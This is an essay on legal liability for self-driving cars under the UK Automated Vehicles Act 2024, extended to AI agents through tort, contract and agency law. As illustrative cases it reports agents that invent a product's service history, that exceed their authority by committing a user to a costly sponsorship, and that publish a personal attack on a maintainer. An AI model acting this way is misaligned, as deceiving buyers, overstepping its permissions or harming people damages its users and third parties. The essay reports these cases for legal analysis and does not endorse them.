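Section 53 makes it a crime to use a vehicle with neither a driver nor licensed oversight, because licensing would achieve little if people could send out vehicles without an operator. The offence can apply to a manager who sends out an unlicensed delivery van as well as to a private owner who sends an empty car to collect the shopping. The maximum sentence for causing serious injury is five years, and there are separate sentences for the basic offence and for causing death. People have a defence if they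 did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that the journey lacked the required driver or oversight. This should protect someone who books a driverless taxi from a company that has lost its licence without announcing it.

### Traffic infractions and shared fault

Section 44 defines a traffic infraction by the legal consequences that would have followed if a person had been in control. The car that did 62 mph in a 50 mph zone is an easy case, because a person driving it would have been speeding.

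Offences that depend on what the driver knew or intended are harder to apply to software. Section 44 treats the imaginary driver's mental state as impossible to prove. Speeding still counts, because it requires no proof of what the driver was thinking. Deliberately driving at somebody would count as dangerous driving, but not as an offence that requires proof of intent.

The assumption may sometimes work against the company. A human driver who fails to report a scrape has a defence under *Harding v Price* if she can prove she did not notice it. If nothing can be proved about the imaginary driver, that defence seems unavailable. A car that drives away from a scrape its sensors missed would then have committed an infraction, though the regulator could take the sensors' failure into account when deciding how to respond.

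This comparison works well for driving because most driving offences depend on what the vehicle did. It would work less well for the agent that invented a service history for a bicycle. A person who tells a buyer the same falsehood commits fraud only if they were dishonest. If nothing could be proved about that person's state of mind, the agent's conduct would not match any offence. A law on AI agents would need another way to describe what the agent had done wrong.

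The Department for Transport's examples of everyday infractions include driving through a red light, stopping on a pedestrian crossing and carrying passengers under 14 without seat belts. The last example is awkward because a user-in-charge has her own duty to make sure children are belted in. As section 44 is worded, one unbelted child could expose the user to prosecution and the company to regulatory action. The department may have been thinking of a driverless taxi, which has no user to hold responsible.

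Section 57 sets a special rule for police directions. An officer can direct an automated vehicle to stop by any signal it could reasonably be expected to receive and react to. If the vehicle does not comply, it will usually have committed an infraction. If its authorisation allows, a car with a user-in-charge can instead immediately issue a transition demand and pass the direction on to the user before the transition period ends. The direction binds the user once she takes control or the period runs out.

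The authorised self-driving entity answers for an infraction even if no one at the company was careless. A no-user-in-charge journey also has an operator. Under the Act, the regulator cannot order the entity to act, compensate anyone or pay a fine for an infraction that appears to have been "wholly caused" by the operator's failure to meet a licensing requirement. The operator can face its own sanctions for that failure.

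Suppose a driverless taxi stops across a tram line. If the operator ignored the entity's instruction to replace worn brakes, and nothing else went wrong, only the operator is responsible. If instead the software misread a sign and the operator's staff then ignored an alert for 20 minutes, the regulator could penalise the entity for the infraction and the operator for failing to respond, assuming the licensing rules require a prompt response. The entity can't use the exception if it contributed even slightly to the infraction.

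This protection is incomplete, because section 8 makes any infraction by a vehicle a ground for suspending or withdrawing its authorisation, with no exception for infractions the operator caused. The entity could therefore avoid a fine and still lose the authorisation its business depends on. A sensible regulator would presumably suspend the operator's licence instead, but the Act leaves that choice to the regulator.

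### Notices, fines and suspension

The Department for Transport expects the regulator not to investigate every infraction, and to begin with advice, warnings and discussion. If these fail, the regulator has four main sanctions for an entity whose vehicle has broken traffic law.

A compliance notice requires the company to do something, or stop doing something, to make similar infractions less likely. For the speeding car, it might require software that recognises temporary signs. A redress notice can require the company to put right or pay for any "loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance" that road users have suffered. Road users include bodies with legal duties towards roads, so a council could recover what it spent clearing a stranded vehicle. If the notice orders payment, the person owed the money can recover it as a debt. Redress under a notice is separate from the insurance claim that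 follows an injury.

The regulator can also impose a monetary penalty. Ministers must set the maximum by regulation and may link it to the turnover of the company and its corporate group, which would stop a very large company from treating penalties as a minor expense. The penalty can grow each day that a company keeps breaching a requirement.

The regulator's most powerful sanction is to vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. It may do this without the company's agreement if a vehicle has committed an infraction, breached a requirement, or no longer passes the self-driving test everywhere it is authorised to drive itself. It can also suspend or temporarily narrow an authorisation on suspicion while it investigates, subject to a procedure that includes rights of appeal. Once a suspension takes effect, an empty vehicle may not start a journey, and a user-in-charge can no longer rely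 on the self-driving feature for immunity unless they could not reasonably have known of the suspension.

Britain has never used such powers, but California has shown what they can do. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them entered a stretch closed for construction. One had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt and nothing collided, then paused driverless freeway rides throughout the United States. A week later its cars were still running on city streets, where they provide more than half a million rides a week, as Fortune reported that month in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*

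Waymo's fleet was restricted from freeways despite an apparently excellent safety record. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The restriction concerned roadworks and the police, both of which appear in Britain's draft principles. A British regulator could respond in the same way by temporarily removing motorways from a vehicle's authorised locations, without taking every car off the road or waiting for somebody to be hurt.

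The case also shows an advantage of making one company responsible for a fleet. When a human driver ignores a closure, the police can deal only with that driver, but every Waymo car could stop using freeways after a single decision. A regulator might similarly let a developer's AI agents keep booking trains while barring them from making bank transfers. It would need the legal power to order this and an agreed way of describing agents' tasks.

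### False or withheld safety information

The regulator will depend heavily on what companies tell it, because they design the software and hold most of the data. It can require them to provide information or make employees available for interview, and someone who fails to comply can face up to two years in prison. It can also obtain a warrant to search their premises.

The heavier penalties are for misleading the regulator about safety. Under section 24, a company that has or is seeking authorisation commits an offence if it gives the regulator information that is false or misleading in a way relevant to the safety of its automated vehicles, or fails to provide relevant information when required. Information is relevant if it would affect a reasonable observer's view of how safely the vehicles are likely to travel. Anyone who destroys or alters such information to stop the regulator getting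 an accurate account also commits an offence. The maximum sentence is five years.

Section 25 raises the maximum sentence to 14 years if the deception hid a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then killed or seriously injured somebody while the self-driving feature was on. Suppose a company's tests show that its cars often fail to detect cyclists at dusk, and it leaves those results out of its application. If one of its cars kills a cyclist at dusk while driving itself, the longer sentence is available. If the car instead kills a pedestrian at noon because of a steering fault nobody knew about, the company has still broken section 24, but the longer sentence is not available because the missing results had nothing to do with the death.

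These prison sentences matter mainly because individuals, as well as companies, can commit the offences. Ministers may require each company to nominate a person responsible for the information it provides. If the company commits an offence under section 24, so does that person, unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. A senior manager who consented to the offence or connived in it is also guilty. Both also seem to face the 14-year maximum, because section 25 applies to anyone who has committed the underlying offence.

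The company has a due diligence defence of its own, so an honest mistake by a careful company is not a crime. Speeding itself leads only to notices and fines for the company, whereas people who hide what they know about the driving can go to prison. This gives the company's engineers a good reason to report a problem they have just found. The approach also seems well suited to AI agents, because their developers also know far more about how often their products fail than any regulator could find out alone.

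### How much is in operation in late 2026

No company is yet an authorised self-driving entity or a licensed operator, and nobody in Britain has been a user-in-charge. The transport minister Lightwood (2026) told Parliament on 17 June, in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, that he would put the final safety principles before it in 2027, depending on the outcome of the consultation. The first authorisation cannot come before then.

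The detailed regulations are further behind. The Act mostly gives ministers powers and objectives, and they have not yet set the authorisation requirements, the licensing rules for operators or the maximum fines. When the Department for Transport collected evidence on these subjects, from 4 December 2025 to 5 March 2026, it was still asking basic questions, such as what should count as good repute. It plans another consultation on how authorisation will work. In late May 2026, UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Work packages before Parliament* listed only one set of regulations made under the Act, which covered passenger permits. According to its *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*, the department still aims to have the whole Act working in 2027, which leaves little time to make so many rules.

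The passenger permit scheme has progressed fastest. Lightwood (2026), in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, announced the regulations on 23 April, and companies have been able to apply since 15 May. A permit, which is separate from an authorisation, lets a company run an automated service that resembles a taxi, private hire car or bus without following the ordinary licensing rules for those services, which assume there is a driver.

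The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency decides whether to grant a permit. In London, Transport for London, the city's transport authority, must also consent to a service that resembles a taxi or private hire car. Connick (2026) explained this arrangement to the London Assembly on behalf of the Department for Transport in *Automated passenger services permitting in London*. A national agency can apply the same safety standards everywhere, while local authorities consider matters such as congestion and how a service fits their transport plans.

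During the pilot phase, permits should last no more than 12 to 18 months, according to the law firm Jones Day's guide *Driverless vehicles on British roads operating under the self-driving pilot scheme* (2026). Once the whole Act is in force, they may last up to five years. Civil sanctions for breaching a permit are not yet available. Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* records that the section on them did not come into force with the rest of the permit scheme in May. The regulations cover suspending or withdrawing a permit, so a company that misbehaves could still lose its permission to operate.

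Uber and Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London's first autonomous ride service on 3 September 2026. TfL had licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, so the service didn't use the new permit route. A licensed driver sits behind the wheel of each car, ready to intervene, and is legally responsible for the whole journey. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reported the next day that no company in London had completed even the first stage of applying for a permit.

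These cars do not travel autonomously in the sense of section 1, however well the Wayve software performs, because somebody is monitoring the road and ready to step in. The driver is not a user-in-charge and has no immunity. The same is true of trials without passengers, which Connick's letter confirms must always have a competent, licensed person who is ready, able and willing to take control.

Several companies hope to remove the driver soon. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), published in October, found that companies testing in the city wanted to launch passenger services before the end of the year. Some cities in the United States and China already had fully driverless services, but none had started in Europe. The committee was not convinced that American safety figures would apply in London. It had heard of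 hesitant cars, unexpected manoeuvres and muddled encounters with the emergency services. It wanted the government to give TfL the power to license the passenger services itself. For now TfL can only give or refuse its consent. It has promised to publish guidance on how it will decide, but has not said when.

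## The view that responsibility should move to developers as agents gain autonomy

In April 2025 four researchers proposed that courts and lawmakers treat AI agents somewhat as the Act treats cars. They argued that the less control a user has over an agent, the more its developer should be responsible for the harm it does. Lisa Soder and Oliver Sussman worked at Interface, the European think tank that published their brief. Julia Smakman and Connor Dunlop worked at its partner, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies data and AI. They had presented an earlier version of the proposal, called an "autonomy scale", at a workshop at the 2024 NeurIPS machine learning conference.

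### Liability follows control

The brief is about tort law, which lets an injured person claim compensation even from somebody they have no contract with. In a typical negligence claim, they must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a kind of harm a reasonable person could have foreseen. This test is hard to apply to agents. If a man uses an agent to sell his bicycle, he can't predict what it will tell buyers, and the developer doesn't know about the sale.

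Interface would base liability on who was best placed to control how the agent operated. Users have some control when they choose where an agent works, write its instructions, monitor it or step in, and a court can ask whether they did these things with reasonable care. If the agent decides when and how to act, the developer's design accounts for most of what happens, so the developer should carry more of the liability.

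There is a practical reason for this besides fairness. Liability is meant to make people more careful, but it can't do that if they couldn't have prevented the harm. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes running agents through limited-liability companies, generally favours holding the humans behind agents to account, but accepts that making a human pay deters nobody where prevention was impracticable. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies similar reasoning to agents that create further agents to do parts of a job. If the developer's design stops the user from seeing what these sub-agents do, the developer can't escape liability by pointing out that the user failed to intervene, because that failure was a foreseeable result of the design.

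### Five levels of autonomy

Interface ranks agents on a scale from level 1 (simple) to level 5 (fully autonomous). The ranking depends on how broad an agent's tasks are, whether the user or the system decides when and how it acts, and how much of the outside world it can reach, from a closed system to the open web. Who is likely to be liable changes with the level, and so does the case for strict liability, under which a party pays for harm even if it took reasonable care.

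| Level | Who should mainly answer for harm | Case for strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | The user, who closely oversees a few narrow tasks | Weak |
| 3 | Unclear: the brief's summary and main text differ | Weak |
| 4 | Increasingly the developer | Depends on built-in checks, such as limits on where the agent can act and sign-off for transactions |
| 5 | Largely the developer | Possibly strong, because access is very open and oversight limited |

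In the brief's summary, responsibility starts moving to developers at level 3, but in the main text, level 3 users are still "in charge" and the move comes at level 4. This inconsistency is a problem for a scheme meant to guide courts, because users and developers are most likely to blame each other at the middle levels.

Interface argues that the companies behind an agent's model and scaffolding should often be jointly responsible, so that an injured person does not have to work out which of them made the crucial mistake. It also suggests insurance that pays victims promptly, as with cars.

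The bicycle agent is hard to place on this scale. Its owner decided when it should start and gave it access to a single marketplace, which suggests a low level of autonomy, but it chose what to tell buyers and closed the sale without asking, as a more autonomous agent would. Interface acknowledges that researchers don't yet have good ways to measure autonomy, partly because autonomy depends on the agent's tools and how people use the agent, as well as on the model.

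It still favours classifying AI by autonomy. Regulators could instead classify AI by capability, which they often estimate roughly from the computing power used in training, or by use, with stricter rules for areas such as hiring. But computing power indicates little about how much oversight a user has, and a general-purpose agent doesn't stay within one use.

### How liability might lead to better controls

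Interface hopes that the levels would influence how companies design agents. If the law held level 5 agents to a higher standard of care, a developer might prefer to sell a level 3 or 4 agent that asks before it spends money. The developer would also have a reason to build an emergency override, a dashboard showing what the agent is doing, and logs that would let a court reconstruct the agent's decisions. Developers would gain much less by giving users these controls if the law treated all agents alike.

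The same incentive could produce controls that exist mainly to shift blame. A developer could make its agent ask for approval 40 times a day, knowing that most people will soon stop reading the requests, and then argue that the user was in charge. The Law Commissions worried about something similar when they refused to let manufacturers' terms of use decide whether a car's user kept her immunity. Interface offers some protection against this because it would judge control by how a reasonable average person interacts with the system, and it calls for developers to provide safeguards for when human oversight falls short. Unless courts applied both tests strictly, developers could still use an approval button as an easy defence.

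### The user who deploys carelessly

The brief concedes that agents differ from cars because driving, though complicated, takes place in a "somewhat bounded domain", whereas an agent may order groceries and then write to a landlord. The Act was less than a year old when the brief appeared, and no automated vehicles were in use on British roads, so nobody could show that the Act's rules gave companies the right incentives or protected users from unfair blame. No authority approved agents before people used them, so users had to take more care in choosing one, and developers had to explain more clearly what theirs could safely do. Stricter liability might also deter small firms, though Interface found little conclusive evidence on this.

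The principle could encourage users to be careless, because somebody else would pay for the harm their agents caused. Someone might give a highly autonomous agent access to her email and bank account, tell it to sort out her finances, and leave for a fortnight's holiday. If less control always meant less liability, the law would protect her better than a neighbour who checked his agent every evening.

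Interface therefore warns against applying its own principle uncritically. It concludes that the best arrangement would leave "neither party fully off the hook". Users would have to choose and oversee an agent carefully, while developers would have to share what they know about its safety and build in enough opportunities for a human to intervene.

This seems right, but it doesn't settle when a court should measure control. The woman on holiday had complete control when she gave the agent her bank details, but none when it made a bad transfer. Under the Act, responsibility for a loose roof strap depends on what would have been obvious when the user switched the feature on. A court could treat agents the same way, holding the user responsible for risks that were obvious when she handed over the task, and the developer responsible for most of what went wrong afterwards.

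### Why the Act does not support a gradual scale

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* contains no levels of autonomy, although Interface describes reliance on them as a defining feature of the British approach to self-driving cars. Under the Act, a feature either passes or fails the self-driving test, and one that passes is either user-in-charge or no-user-in-charge.

The best-known levels of automation are the six defined by SAE International, an engineering body, which run from no automation to full automation. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission borrowed some of SAE's vocabulary but chose not to tie their scheme to its levels. SAE calls its scale technical rather than legal. A level records what the designers intended a feature to do, and SAE accepts that no complete set of tests could verify it. The commissions also found that people, including those who worked in the field,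 understood the levels quite differently. They wanted a regulator to check that a car drove well enough for the law to treat its user differently, which a level based on the designers' intentions can't show.

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission also rejected duties that would have given users a halfway status. According to the summary of their report, SAE suggests that a user should respond to an evident failure such as a burst tyre, even without a transition demand from the car. German law has a similar rule for "obvious circumstances", and French law requires users to respond to emergency vehicles. The commissions thought this was too much to ask of people who had no duty to pay attention. Even alert drivers often fail to control a car after a blowout, and a user who is deaf or playing loud music may not hear a siren. A user-in-charge therefore has to respond only to a proper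 transition demand.

After a transition demand, the user keeps her immunity until the transition period ends, and normally loses it then. Interface treats the demand as an example of liability moving gradually, but it warns the user without ever making her partly responsible for the driving.

The brief also misstates the Act. Its introduction correctly explains that the user-in-charge is not criminally liable for what the car does in self-driving mode. But when the brief turns to agents, it states that the Act makes users liable when they are "in charge", and concludes that users should answer for agents at levels 1 to 3. Section 47 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* in fact exempts the user-in-charge from that criminal liability. A closely supervised agent is more like a car with driver assistance, whose driver answers for everything. The nearest equivalent of a user-in-charge is someone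 who has left an agent to work and need only respond if it asks.

The brief also mistakenly treats the company as liable for driving offences, perhaps because the official notes on the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* describe regulated companies that "will assume liability for the way that an automated vehicle drives". For journeys without a user-in-charge, the brief makes the developer or manufacturer fully accountable and leaves out the licensed operator.

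### What survives the corrections

The Act is weak support for a sliding scale of responsibility, but the scale may still be a good idea. The Act needed a sharp line because a criminal court has to find a defendant guilty or not guilty. A civil court can often divide damages, for example by making the developer pay 70% and the user 30%, so a sliding scale suits it quite well. Interface would need a separate argument for the scale, though, because its proposal is about compensation and the immunity it cites applies only to crimes.

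A narrower version of the idea that liability follows control still holds. The law should not blame people for failing to watch something it has told them they need not watch, and the company that designed the system can correct a fault for every user at once. But the Act releases the user only after a public authority has decided that the car can drive safely without her attention. Advertising an agent as fully autonomous does not show that it can act safely without supervision, and a user who relies on the advertisement may be putting other people's money or safety at risk.

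*Embodied AI* (2025), which covers robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, recommends that policymakers define a counterpart to the Act's authorised self-driving entity. One concern it raises is how running a newer model on a robot's existing hardware affects the original manufacturer's liability. Naming a responsible company in advance would settle this without having to measure autonomy. It would also help the injured cyclist if one company trained the agent's model and another wrote its scaffolding.

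### Autonomy as a design choice

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats an agent's autonomy as a decision by its developer, whereas Interface describes responsibility moving as agents gain autonomy, almost as if nobody decided how much they have. The paper's five levels depend on whether the user is an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A collaborator can take over the agent's work at any time, while a consultant can pause the agent and ask for changes but may be unable to take control directly. The same underlying model could power an agent at any level, and a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

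Their essay is about design, but it strengthens the case for holding developers liable, because a company that chose to make the user a mere observer can hardly claim that progress made the user's lack of control unavoidable. They also propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" describing how an agent behaves. These would provide an outside check on an agent's level of autonomy, which SAE levels lack.

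However, courts should be cautious about relying on autonomy alone. In one of the paper's examples, a program that can use only a calculator but runs in the background without supervision has high autonomy, yet can do little harm. Interface partly avoids this problem by also counting access to outside tools.

Researchers still don't agree on what to measure when rating an agent's autonomy. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), some scales are based on how well an agent performs tasks, some on its role when it works with the user, and others on the user's role, so each side in a lawsuit could choose the scale that favoured its case.

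*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) offers another scale, from "hands on" to "mind off", for organisations that use agents. An organisation sets the level according to how much accountability it will accept, so whoever grants more autonomy takes on more responsibility. With a consumer agent, that could be the developer who offers an unattended mode or the user who switches it on, so the scale would not settle a dispute between them.

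A fixed level may also go out of date. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) describes, in a discussion of copyright, how a system and its user adapt to each other until nobody can trace an idea to one or the other. A special rule for these cases would only shift the dispute to which cases it covers. Liability could raise the same problem. If the bicycle agent has spent a year learning from its owner's upbeat adverts, its claim about the brakes may partly reflect his influence, and the level it had when he bought it may no longer describe how they work together.

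### Judging the harmful step

Yao (2026) proposes in *Acting with AI* that courts classify the step that caused harm, not the agent as a whole. One case behind the proposal concerns Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. The organisers threatened to bar him when he said he couldn't pay, and he eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

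A court would examine the agent's log for four things:

- whether a human had set an overall goal;
- whether a chain of smaller goals or actions connected that goal to the harmful step;
- whether the step was within the agent's permissions;
- whether the agent crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by doing something irreversible or legally binding.

The sponsorship was a means of getting to Davos, even though Heyneman had not authorised it. Yao compares him to someone who hires an independent contractor. That person specifies the result but not the method, and is generally not liable if the contractor's methods are wrongful. The developer, or the company that deployed the agent, may then be liable for letting it make large commitments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. If the agent had pursued an aim of its own, the user's liability would end and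 the developer would face strict liability for a defective product.

One agent can move between these categories within a single task, so assigning it a single autonomy level would hide differences between its actions. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its work. Its operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, respond to comments and write a blog, and had not reviewed the post. The operator delegated that work in the ordinary way, but when the agent turned criticism into a personal attack, it came closer to pursuing a new aim. Publishing the post without review also raised the question of whether safeguards were missing.

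The user's choices still affect who is liable. Yao thinks that someone who knowingly switches on an autonomous mode may bear a larger share of the fault, provided the waiver was informed, specific and proportionate to the risk. But permission to send replies does not include permission to invent damaging claims about people. By the same reasoning, the bicycle seller could let his agent answer buyers without authorising it to make up a service record. The developer would probably carry most of the liability, with a share for the seller if he had ignored clear warnings.

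This seems fairer than a fixed level, but it has three weaknesses. An AI agent has no money or legal standing, so an injured person cannot sue it as they could a human contractor, and Yao has to put the developer in the contractor's place. The proposal also rests on American law, which a British court need not follow. Finally, it depends entirely on logs that the developer usually controls. If records are missing or selective, Yao would let courts draw conclusions against whoever controlled the logging.

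Some of the controls Yao wants already exist in coding tools, which may request approval before they edit files or use the network. Such controls are lacking for actions with legal consequences, such as signing a contract or publishing an accusation. Yao's proposal is a more precise version of Interface's hope that liability would encourage approval steps, because the agent would request approval where a mistake could seriously harm someone.

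### Loss of control as a reason for liability

According to the law firm Baker Botts, defendants in California civil cases have been unable to argue since 1 January 2026 that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The rule applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). Defendants may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and how much others were at fault. A user could therefore try to show that the developer had left no practical way to stop the agent.

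*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests a much harsher rule for users, modelled on Britain's Animals Act 1971. The user would be the agent's "keeper", and anyone who knew that an agent was dangerous and lost control of it would be liable for the resulting harm, whatever their state of mind. Losing control would be a reason to impose liability, whereas Interface treats it as a reason to reduce liability. But the paper acknowledges that the rule would probably depend on foreseeability in practice. If an agent had never behaved dangerously before, its keeper would not know of the danger and would escape liability. The developer will often know of the danger sooner, because it can test the agent before release and learn from what the agent does for thousands of other people.

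## The view that users should answer for the agents they send out

On this view, the user is the agent's principal because the user is the one who wants something done, such as booking a hotel room or finding a buyer for a bicycle, even though the developer may know how often the agent fails. In agency law, a principal is the person on whose behalf another acts and whom those acts may bind. The view's main support comes from contract law, where courts were holding people to deals made by their machines long before anyone could send out an AI agent.

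### Why the user looks like a principal

*AI and the Law* (2025), a Law Commission discussion paper on how AI may test English law, describes a person who tells an agent to plan and book a holiday. The agent chooses a destination, looks for somewhere to stay, keeps to a budget and buys the flights. The hotel may have an agent too, and the two agents might agree on a room and a price with little or no human involvement.

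Suppose a traveller's AI agent books four nights at a hotel for £400, with no refunds. The traveller chose the goal, supplied the card and will stay in the room. The hotel has her name and payment details, but it can't see what she told her agent and may not know which company built it. If she refuses to pay, she is the obvious person to pursue, since the developer may be in another country and wasn't the one who wanted the room.

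If the booking did not bind her, she could keep or disown it as she pleased. She might find a similar room for £300 the next morning and complain that she had never approved the first one. Hotels would soon insist that a human confirm every booking, or refuse to deal with agents at all, and users would lose most of the convenience of using one. This is probably the best argument for the view, because it applies even when the user has done nothing wrong.

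The Automated Vehicles Act likewise leaves the user-in-charge responsible for tolls, but not for how the vehicle drives. Anyone who wants users to answer for how an agent does a job, as well as for what the job costs, needs a further argument.

### Deals that nobody read

Two parties usually make a contract when one accepts the other's offer, and an English court looks at what they appeared to agree rather than what they privately intended. Neither offer nor acceptance needs a human to be present. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), Lord Denning said that the owner of an automatic ticket machine makes an offer by presenting it as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by paying.

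The High Court went further in 2007, in a case about insurance software from Software Solutions Partners. Brokers typed in a customer's details, and the software worked out quotes from the insurers' rules, decided whether the risk was acceptable and issued the policy. Nobody at the insurer looked at it first. The court still held the insurer to the policy, because by using the software it had invited brokers to make contracts that way.

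The Singapore Court of Appeal examined the problem more fully in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency trading platform, where B2C2 used a program that offered to sell the currency ether at about 10 bitcoin each, far above the market price, when the platform had few or no other orders. On 19 April 2017, after Quoine had failed to make necessary changes to several critical systems, the platform forcibly closed some customers' positions and placed orders on their behalf to buy ether at the best price available. It matched those orders with B2C2's offers. Quoine then reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

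B2C2 won when a majority of four judges upheld the finding that Quoine was liable for reversing the trades, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). The traders had not known in advance that their programs would make these contracts, or on what terms, but the majority did not see this as an obstacle. The traders had chosen to deal through algorithms and had not bargained for a right to review the results. The judges refused to consider what the traders would have agreed face to face on a trading floor, because they had not chosen to trade that way.

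The customers who bought the overpriced ether resemble consumers more closely than B2C2 does. They had not written the software that placed their orders and had no part in the fault that triggered it, yet the court treated their trades as valid contracts. The company that ran the faulty system was liable to B2C2 because it had tried to undo the trades. Holding users to a deal therefore doesn't settle who should ultimately bear the loss.

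### Mistakes by an agent

The traveller who lets an agent book her hotel has also chosen to let software make her contracts, so that part of the reasoning in *Quoine* seems to apply to her. The court's ruling on mistakes is much harder to apply.

A contract can be void if one side was mistaken about a term and the other side knew. When two programs make the deal, no human knows of a mistake at that moment, so the Singapore Court of Appeal considered the programmer's state of mind instead. It asked whether B2C2's programmer had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he had set out to profit from that. It decided that he had not. This approach suited deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input, because the programmer's intentions could explain what they did.

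An AI agent's developer has no comparable intentions about a particular hotel. Suppose the traveller's agent asks for 14 nights instead of four, and the hotel's agent accepts while the hotel's owner is asleep. Neither developer has thought about the booking. Under the majority's approach, the traveller would presumably owe the hotel for 14 nights. Her case would be stronger if she could show that the owner had already noticed agents making this error and had left the system running to profit from it, because the court also considered anything learned before the contract was made.

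The doctrine would not help if her agent had merely misjudged the hotel. In *Smith v Hughes*, an 1871 English case, a racehorse trainer agreed to buy oats after seeing a sample, then refused them because they were new and he had wanted old ones. The judges thought his belief that they were old was not enough to free him from the contract, even if the seller knew of it, unless their age was part of the bargain. An agent makes the same kind of mistake if it books a room above a nightclub because it assumed from the photographs that the room would be quiet.

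Lord Mance, who dissented in *Quoine*, would have given more protection to the person with the faulty software. According to *Algorithmic Contracts*, his judgment would let a court set a contract aside if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have found it obvious that something fundamental had gone wrong, even if nobody knew at the time. This looks like the better test for AI agents. It would protect the traveller only from errors that a sensible hotelier would have spotted, so sellers could still rely on ordinary bookings.

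American legislation addresses the question more directly. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. The official commentary treats such an agent as a tool and its user as generally responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw that AI might one day let programs act autonomously, and left the courts to adapt the law. The more cautious federal E-Sign Act of 2000 protects a contract made through an electronic agent only if the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person it would bind. The parties will dispute that attribution when an agent has ignored its instructions.

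English law has no recent official answer. The Law Commission's *Smart contracts* advice of November 2021 concluded that existing law could support contracts that computer programs carry out automatically. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on liability for AI harms. Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the statement expressly excludes how AI forms contracts. The Law Commission's *Fourteenth programme of law reform* (2025) has ten projects, including one on product liability, but none on agency law. An English court would probably start from the car park and insurance software cases, and could follow either the Singapore majority or Lord Mance, since neither binds it.

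### When the agent goes beyond its instructions

Under agency law, a principal must honour a deal she did not want if the agent had her actual permission to make it (actual authority). She may also have to honour a deal she never permitted if she led the other side to believe that the agent had permission (apparent authority). Otherwise the deal does not bind her unless she later approves it, and the other side can usually sue the agent for claiming a power it did not have.

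Sebastian Heyneman had not given his agent actual authority to agree to the 24,000-franc sponsorship at Davos. Under these rules, whether he was bound would depend on how the agent's authority appeared to the organisers. If the agent wrote in his name from his own email account, they had little reason to doubt that he had agreed. But if they knew they were dealing with an AI system, a court might expect them to check with him before relying on such a large promise.

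The messages an agent sends while negotiating a deal can also cause trouble for its user. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce thinks a person may be liable for a chatbot's false statement if the chatbot made it on that person's behalf or the person adopted it. The man selling his bicycle could hardly deny that a message about the brakes, sent from his own marketplace account, was sent on his behalf. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, he would have to show that he believed the message and had reasonable grounds to do so, although he had never read it.

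The comparison with a human agent is imperfect because software is not a legal person. It can't agree to act for anyone or owe duties to its principal, and the organisers in Davos could not sue it for exceeding its authority. The Law Commission discusses making some AI systems legal persons, which might fill gaps in liability. But it warns that developers could use them to shield themselves from liability, and an agent without money would not be worth suing. It also doubted in 2025 that any existing system was advanced enough for legal personality.

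A defender of the user-as-principal view can reply that courts have decided cases without treating software as a legal agent. In the 2007 case, the insurer simply used a computer system to make contracts. The judges in *Quoine* likened the trading platform to a messaging app and saw no need to treat its operator as anyone's agent.

This answers the objection, but it leaves the user with less protection. The limits of an agent's authority also limit what a principal has to honour. A tool has no authority to exceed, so if an AI agent is only a tool, its user is bound by everything it signs. The majority in *Quoine* left a little room for limits, because they described traders who would accept whatever the algorithms did "within the ambit of their programmed parameters". A £500 spending limit that the traveller had set would presumably count as a parameter, but "somewhere nice, not too expensive"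 probably would not.

A human agent also has to be loyal, which rules out secret commissions. Bristows' *AI agents are starting to act for consumers* raises the worry that a consumer's AI agent may put commercial incentives before the user's interests. Ashurst describes an example from Britain's consumer regulator in which a personal agent watches prices, negotiates offers, switches providers and makes purchases for a consumer. If the developer took a commission from one energy supplier, the agent might sign the consumer up to a poor tariff, and she would have a principal's obligations without the protection of an agent's duty of loyalty. The law could fix this by making the developer owe her that duty, since the developer collects the commission and, unlike the software, is a legal person.

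### How negligence law would judge a user

Contract law does little for people outside the contract. If the bicycle's buyer had lent it to her brother before the brakes failed, he would have had no contract with the seller and would probably have had to prove negligence.

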